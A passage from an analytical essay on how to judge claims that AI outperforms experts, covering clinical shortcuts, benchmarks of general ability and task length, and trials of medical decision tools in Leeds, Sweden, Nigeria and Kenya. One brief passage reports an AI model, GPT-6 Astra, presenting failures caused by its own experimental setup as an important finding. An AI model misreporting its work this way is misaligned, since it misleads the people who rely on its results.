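A model can also score well by picking up what the doctors already think. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hospital record contains both the patient's condition and the staff's reaction to it. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, orders a lactate test. A model that has learned to raise its estimate whenever someone orders this test will predict sepsis well, but its prediction will give that doctor no new information.

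The discharge summaries leaked information from after the event. The lactate order, by contrast, is already in the record when the model makes its forecast, so a check for information from the future would find nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no test results, vital signs or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

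The clearest example is an early version of a sepsis warning model from Epic, a company that sells health-record software. Epic reported an AUROC between 76% and 83%, but outside researchers measured 63%. In another evaluation, Yang and colleagues found that the model scored 62% on forecasts made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded forecasts made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the score fell to 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss. They caution that this exclusion also changes which patients remain, so the fall doesn't measure exactly how much the model's score depended on the doctors.

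An updated version of the Epic model did much better. Its AUROC was 82–92% overall and 80–90% when researchers counted only the period before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture, or, if nobody had, before patients met the criteria. The shortcut is therefore a reason to test each model before the point of suspicion, but it doesn't show that such models in general only reflect what doctors already know.

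A model can legitimately use a clinician's judgment as an input. Wittman's formula relied on psychiatrists' ratings, and the Wells score includes the doctor's opinion. This becomes a problem when a hospital buys a tool to notice what its staff have missed, or installs it where staff order fewer tests and the clues are absent. The emergency records in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment also contained such clues. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan. Since o1 and the two physicians read the same notes, these clues can't explain o1's lead, but some of the 62 correct answers at admission may have been in the notes for any careful reader to find.

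## Judging what a win over experts says about general ability

A person who diagnoses difficult cases better than specialists can almost certainly do other things, such as explain the diagnosis to the patient or notice that the patient's leg is in a cast. People usually acquire these abilities together, so one is good evidence of the others. This inference fails for statistical rules. Burgess's score, for example, forecast parole violations better than prison psychiatrists did, but it had no other abilities.

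Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level systems, which get as many answers right as people do, from human-like systems, which also make similar mistakes and are unsure about the same questions. A machine can solve as many mathematics problems as people do by very different methods, and then we can't assume it has their other abilities. To judge whether a win shows general ability, a reader needs to know how often a system without it would have won the same test.

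### How far one win should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is general, meaning that it could do a wide range of intellectual work, including tasks nobody built it for, and an 80% chance that it is narrow. The system then beats a group of experts on one fixed test, which a general system would win 90% of the time and a narrow one 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any others.

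Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be general, and 18 of those would beat the experts. Of the 80 narrow systems, 48 would beat them. So 18 of the 66 winners would be general, and a win should raise the reader's estimate that a system is general from 20% to about 27%.

A win over experts is weak evidence of general ability because narrow systems often beat experts. Formulas clearly won in nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected and tied in most of the rest, so the 60% figure is not far from the historical record.

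Now suppose that the system beats experts on many unlike tasks without being retrained in between. A general system might do this only 60% of the time, and a narrow one perhaps 2% of the time. Out of 100 systems, 20 of them general, the winners would then include 12 general systems and 1.6 narrow ones on average, so a winner would have about an 88% chance of being general. The table shows variations, all starting from 20%.

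| What the reader learns (invented numbers) | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | New probability that the system is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win on a fixed test | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| One win by a very large margin | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Three wins on fixed tests, if independent | 73% | 22% | 46% |
| Wins on many unlike tasks, no retraining | 60% | 2% | 88% |
| The same wins, after training for each kind of task | 60% | 20% | 43% |

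A large win over experts is no stronger evidence of general ability than a small one if large wins are rarer than small ones by the same factor for general and narrow systems. Wittman's scale beat the psychiatrists by a wide margin, and it only added up 30 items.

Three wins are better evidence of general ability than one only if a narrow system could easily have won some of the tests and lost others. Winning on three sets of written medical cases adds little to winning on one, because a system that has learned enough from medical text to win on one set will probably win on all three.

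The last row allows for training aimed at the tasks being tested. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare some AI training to a school teaching to the SAT, an American college entrance exam. If developers have trained a system for each kind of task, its many wins may show only that it has many narrow skills.

### What one LLM can do that no rule could

The strongest counterargument is that no statistical rule was ever a candidate for general ability. People had to prepare the facts for every formula, but an LLM reads the notes as the staff wrote them. If the notes mention a hip cast, the model can allow for it even though nobody planned for broken legs. It can also suggest a diagnosis that nobody listed in advance, and the same model can write software or check a contract.

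In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several unrelated jobs. From a single prompt, and apparently without any public instructions, it worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. Asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are funding. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester.

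The third job was to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the list, and Mollick found no major errors in it. Mollick ran these trials alone and chose the tasks himself. But the tasks have little in common, and no formula could have done any of them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the work without knowing who had done it. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled in one generation of models, and those models are now more than a year old.

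So 20% is the wrong starting point for a leading LLM in late 2026, because evidence like that in the fourth row of the table is already available. For the same reason, a new report of an LLM beating physicians adds information about medicine but very little to the case for general ability, which already rests on the varied tasks the model can do.

A model that does well across many fields can still be weaker in some of them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate scores for some fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206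 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

A model's ability can be uneven within medicine too. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview far outscored doctors on questions about managing patients but greatly overestimated the chance of an infection, which a hospital would have had no reason to expect from the management scores alone.

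### Tests on unfamiliar ground

A test of transfer checks whether an ability survives a change in the setting or the problem. A system can fail even the mildest version, which keeps the task and changes only the place, such as the hospital. Epic's early sepsis model, for example, did much worse when outside researchers tested it in 2021 than in Epic's own figures. Dataset shift, a difference between the cases a system was built on and those it is later used on, can lower accuracy even when the task stays the same.

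For LLMs, researchers also have to rule out memorization. In SWE-bench, a widely used software test, models try to fix real bugs from public projects. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models had to name the file containing a bug, given only the bug's description. The models succeeded far more often on projects in the benchmark than on other projects, which suggests that they had seen the benchmark's code in training.

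One way around this is to use code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) has ten tasks from companies' private software, such as getting billing right or moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%. The benchmark reports 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and software, so each combination probably tried each task eight times. Ten tasks are too few for a precise score, since a single task can change it by up to ten points. The benchmark also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar code and how much from the tasks themselves. But it is a better guide than a test on public code to how a model will do on a company's own systems.

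Some early signs of general ability did not hold up. Romero and colleagues recall that tests around 2024 seemed to show LLMs nearly matching people at working out what someone else believes. Follow-up studies found the ability brittle and concluded that the models had relied on shallow shortcuts. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

The most demanding tests, such as the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series, use problems designed so that familiarity can't help. On the second version, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts and took a median of 2.2 minutes, while leading AI systems scored below 5% when it came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues treated this as one of the more durable human advantages.

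The advantage didn't last. In the third version, the player has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and in effect matched human performance.

A narrow system would almost never match Astra's score on this test of interactive reasoning, so the score is much better evidence of general ability than a win on medical cases. It still covers only one kind of problem. The blog of MindStudio, an AI company, reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence. The blog adds that Astra took the test with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models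 in OpenAI's chart took it under less favourable conditions. The chart may therefore exaggerate the jump, but that doesn't affect Astra's own score.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers record or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

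The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

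Forecasters have underestimated this growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for the model released two and a half months earlier. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need. It has since added longer tasks.

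Horizons measure something that scores on short questions don't, because a 27-hour task consists of many steps that depend on each other. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which METR's earlier data fitted a simple pattern, where a model runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every hour of human work in the task. If the pattern still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 7 to 9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. These figures are only illustrations, because newer models may be better at catching their own mistakes, but the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons is likely to be large.

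### Work that is hard to score

METR's time horizons mostly come from software tasks whose results can be checked. Its November update also included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

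AI may be improving faster at tasks that are easy to check because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as with code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of ability since 2024, but doubted for the same reason that it extends to work that is hard to check.

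Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called it a "growing chasm". They also called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. But AI is also improving at open-ended tasks, so it is hard to say whether the gap is widening or progress on those tasks is just harder to measure.

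Epoch has the most detailed evidence, because it tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the same criteria it would apply to an employee (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

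Hong and colleagues warn that models that met 65% of the criteria may have met the easier ones, so the score doesn't show that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Choosing a sensible question and running the code would still have met some of the criteria, even though the conclusion was wrong.

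The average also understates progress because dropping tasks that models can do leaves a harder set. Epoch removed a basic charting task, for example, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. A buyer who chose between them by the index would have missed this large difference.

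These grades are ratings, so they show how close a model comes to what Epoch wants. Some shortfalls may be matters of taste. The first version of Mollick's Auden course was accurate but joyless, and it was hard to tell whether the model had poor taste or the instructions were too vague. But the models also judged their own work poorly, which is not a matter of taste. Fable fixed each problem in the course within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself. In Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't tell which of its answers are poor needs someone else to check them, even if its average is high.

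The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test still. It uses real freelance projects in fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and people compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5, since replaced, raised this to 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Even after this more than sixfold increase, the professionals did better on about five projects in six.

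Meehl made nearly the same division when he left open-ended questions to experts. LLMs can now handle many such questions, but a similar division still affects which of their results get published. Researchers mostly build benchmarks from work that is easy to check, and models are also easiest to train on that work. Superhuman claims therefore come mainly from the part of expert work where AI is strongest, and readers who generalise from them to the rest of the job will tend to expect too much.

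A hospital choosing a tool for one task may not need general ability. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a small network trained only to forecast readmission from tables of measurements did far better at that task than GPT-5.

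## Judging whether accuracy improves results in practice

A hospital with an accurate tool still has to find out whether its patients do better. For that to happen, the tool's answer has to reach a clinician in time and improve what the clinician does, and accuracy tests don't measure either of these.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In 1971 surgeons and computer scientists at the University of Leeds tested a program on 304 patients admitted with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded each patient's symptoms and signs, and the program used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each of seven conditions. Its most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8% of the patients. The most senior doctor who saw each patient was right for 79.6%, even though that doctor often examined the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

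The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients whose pain had no serious cause. The senior doctors recognised 75 of the 85 and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 such patients. Following the program would therefore have spared many patients an unnecessary operation. But the researchers hid its answers from the surgical team to avoid influencing treatment, so nobody knew whether doctors who saw the answers would act on them.

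In a second trial at Leeds, the doctors' own diagnoses improved but slipped back after the trial ended, so the program had not taught them anything lasting. They may have improved partly because they recorded every case carefully and knew that someone would check.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared results at eight British hospitals before and after the program was introduced, using 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see a patient, usually a junior, made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

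These are good results for a hospital, but a before-and-after study also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. The program came with a structured form for patient details, and some doctors received regular feedback on their performance. Doctors who had only the form reached 56.7% accuracy, and those who also had the computer reached 64.8%. The share of patients for whom the first doctor made no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Since the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, some of the gain came from doctors writing down an answer.

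The program did much worse than it had in 1971. In the 5,739 cases where the researchers could check, its most probable diagnosis was right 68.2% of the time, not much more often than the doctors using it. Adams and colleagues warned against crediting the computer with all of the improvement, because the overall package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to work more carefully.

### Separating the program from its paperwork

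In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) looked for studies of whether such tools improved care. Of the 15 they examined closely, only one met their standards. They rejected the eight-hospital study partly because the hospitals had used different protocols, which in effect made it eight separate studies.

The study they accepted was a 1992 trial by Wellwood and colleagues, who randomly assigned 40 doctors to four groups. The doctors saw 5,193 patients. The table gives the results as Liu and colleagues recalculated them.

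| What the doctors had | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Appendicitis recognised at first diagnosis | Burst appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,610 | 42.8% | 28.4% | 1.3% |
| Structured forms | 1,598 | 38.2% | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Forms and the Leeds program | 986 | 38.5% | 47.9% | 0.6% |
| Forms, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 45.6% | 0.7% |

The forms reduced admissions by almost five percentage points, and adding the program made no further difference. Admissions fell further when doctors also attended feedback meetings. No group had forms and feedback but no program, so the trial can't show whether feedback would have worked as well without the program. The differences in burst appendixes could be due to chance, because there were only 46 in total.

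Doctors who had the program used it in only half of the eligible cases, and they had its output before making a diagnosis in 39%. The trial measured the effect of offering doctors the program, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying one. It was a weaker test of how much the program could help if doctors always used it. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer, but that range depends heavily on their assumptions.

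They also found that tools for abdominal pain were much more accurate at the hospital that developed them than elsewhere, and more accurate when the developers ran the test. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reports that one such program was only 48–59% accurate in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals.

Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, judged the computer less accurate than clinicians and little used, but accepted that patients had done better in hospitals that introduced it. He credited much of the effect to structured data collection and some to feedback. If he was right, a tool can improve care without being more accurate than its users, because filling in the form makes them ask the right questions.

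### Two generations of computer-aided mammography

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas on the image, and the radiologist decided whether to call the woman back. Early studies suggested that it found cancers that radiologists missed, and clinics adopted it widely.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, used records of about 222,000 women to compare clinics that did and did not adopt computer-aided detection software. After adoption, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*,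 studied more than 600,000 later mammograms. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

Two large studies found no sign of the gain that early tests had suggested, though neither randomised women, so other differences between the groups could have hidden a small benefit. Software that marks more cancers doesn't help if it also marks many harmless spots and the radiologist can't tell the two apart.

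The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer system in a different role. It randomised more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI first scored each image for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

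Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not prove a benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so AI screening was shown to be not meaningfully worse on this measure, but was not shown to be better. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without more false alarms.

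The newer software was much more accurate than the old, and the hospitals also used it differently. In MASAI, the AI's score decided how many radiologists read an image, so some of its value didn't depend on radiologists following its advice. No trial has separated the effect of better accuracy from the effect of using the software differently. MASAI measured detection and workload, and it will take much longer to establish whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

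### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases either with their usual resources only or with GPT-4 as well. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, given a carefully written prompt, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

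Most of an AI's advantage can disappear when a doctor uses it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI is right about 90 patients out of 100 and a doctor about 74. Both are right about 70, so the AI alone is right about 20 and the doctor alone about four. A doctor who always follows the AI gets 90 right, and one who can always tell which of them is right gets 94. But a doctor who accepts the AI's answer in a third of their disagreements, chosen at random, gets 70 + 20/3 + 4 × 2/3, or about 79. In general, a doctor who accepts it in a random fraction *f* of disagreements gets 74 + 16*f* right. On this rough model, Goh's physicians behaved as if they had sided with GPT-4 in one disagreement out of eight.

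The loss doesn't always occur. On the management cases that Brodeur and colleagues later reused, doctors with GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone and better than doctors without it. Readers can't predict from the AI's and the doctors' separate scores alone whether the loss will occur.

Members of the public can lose even more of an AI's advantage. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the full scenario, the LLMs alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same LLMs did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Many gave the chatbot only part of the story, or did not pick the right suggestion from its answer. An AI tested on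 a complete written case doesn't depend on a user's description, but a patient at home also has to gather and describe the facts.

### Examining the notes or the patient

The result of a study with real patients can depend on who is chosen to judge the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) showed this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. An LLM then commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

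The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the tool's comments, and after 95% of visits they reported that it had helped them provide better care. The researchers also chose 59 patients for whom the on-site physician had found serious problems in the first plan or a large change between the two plans, and asked academic physicians to judge those patients' plans from the written notes.

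| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before LLM comments | After |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | 63% |
| On-site physicians, the 59 selected patients | 93% | 90% |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63% | 48% |

The academics saw a clear improvement, while the on-site physicians saw differences small enough to be due to chance. One explanation is that someone reading notes can check only whether the diagnosis and treatment fit what the health worker wrote down. If the health worker missed a symptom, the notes can be consistent and still wrong. The other is that the academics judged better because they had more training. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risk the academics may have understood better.

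The researchers ran laboratory tests on patients for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, which gave evidence that did not depend on either group's opinion. After the LLM's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients without malaria, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three. This supports the on-site physicians, though the tests provide no evidence about blood pressure.

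Health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Following more of them would not have solved the problem, because the recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The AI's advantage was close to zero, compared with 16 points in the example above, so a person who couldn't tell good advice from bad had nothing to gain. When the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and physicians.

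Patients in this study received the physician's treatment whatever the LLM recommended, so the study could not test whether following the LLM's recommendations would improve their health. A larger trial in Kenya did measure patients' health.

### Two studies at the same clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with a three-year diploma. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to an LLM as the clinician types. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision. Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has since been replaced.

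Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who did not know which group a visit came from graded the notes of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 29 per 100 visits, compared with 35 without it) and 13% fewer treatment errors.

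This is a large improvement, but it was measured only from the notes. Pairs of physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether there had been a diagnostic error (κ of 0.23). The tool also prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, which could raise grades without changing the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

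*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics, run by mostly independent researchers and using an outcome closer to patients' health. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group they were in. The outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted.

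The raw failure rates were 2.2% with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). The table shows the adjusted results as odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome with the tool divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
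| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The tool clearly improved the notes, as in the earlier study, but it did not clearly reduce treatment failures. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

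### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

In the raw figures, the AI group did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but after adjustment it did better. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Such imbalances arise easily when researchers randomise 103 clinicians instead of thousands of patients.

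Imbalance matters if some clinics have more failures than others, for example because their patients are sicker. In the invented numbers below, a tool helps at every clinic but looks harmful overall.

| Invented example | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
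| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

This is the most likely reason for the disagreement in the Kenyan trial, and it makes the adjusted figure the better guide. But the adjusted figure also depends more on the statistical model, and its confidence interval still includes the possibility of no effect. In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the analysis pulled each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

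### What a 2% failure rate can detect

Only 196 patients in the whole trial had a treatment failure, so a few more in either group would have changed the result noticeably. The researchers had planned for a large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

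The trial's researchers multiplied their own estimate by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With the same multiplier, and ignoring patients who drop out, the formula gives these totals for both groups combined.

| Fall in the failure rate | Relative reduction | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 50% | about 7,000 |
| 2% to 1.54% | 23% | about 39,000 |
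| 2% to 1.8% | 10% | about 220,000 |

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but far too small to detect a 23% reduction reliably. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take a sample of about 139,000. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit but inconclusive about a modest one. The researchers' central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would still be worth having from a tool that costs four cents per patient.

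The 14-day outcome may also have missed some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told the broadcaster about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, and when Njeri listened to his chest she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says the boy would have gone home without the alert. He might have recovered from his cold within two weeks and been counted as a success. One case can't show how often this happens, but here a tool that only reads notes helped a clinician find something that wasn't in them.

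### When accuracy reached patients

In the Kenyan trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool gave a red alert and rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions about the advice justified in only 28% of cases. Much of the tool's potential benefit was therefore lost in how clinicians responded to its alerts.

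Korom and colleagues describe how Penda reduced this loss in the earlier study. In testing, the tool gave its advice when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks to the moment a clinician finished each part of the notes. Penda also had to speed up the tool, which responded too slowly at busy times. In the first month, clinicians with the tool still left almost as many serious warnings unresolved as those without it, whose warnings the system recorded but did not show.

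Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, against 40% in the other group. The reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% in the first month to 16% afterwards. Feedback had a similar effect in the Leeds trial, and here too it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI, because nobody tested the coaching without it. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice, so their trial is a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches the tool on.

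Timely advice and coaching help only if the advice is better than what the clinician would have done anyway, which was doubtful in Nigeria. They also help less where care is already good. Penda's clinics had regular audits and earlier decision tools, and Agweyu and colleagues suspect that clinics with less support would gain more. Advice also can't prevent failures that don't depend on decisions at the clinic. A patient who can't afford the medicine will come back unwell even after a correct diagnosis. The AI in MASAI could affect outcomes more easily, because it changed who read each image and the outcome depended directly on that reading.

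The most informative trial would compare people working as usual, people with the AI, the AI alone, and people who get the new forms, training or feedback without the AI. The last group would help separate the AI's effect from the effects of those other changes. Few tools will have this evidence, but a hospital can learn something without such a trial by first running a tool silently, as Penda did for the clinicians without access. Staff can then count how often the tool's advice differed from their decisions, check what happened to those patients, and estimate how many failures the tool could have prevented. If the estimate is two in 1,000 patients, a small pilot could not show whether the tool works.

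## Why clinicians left accurate rules unused

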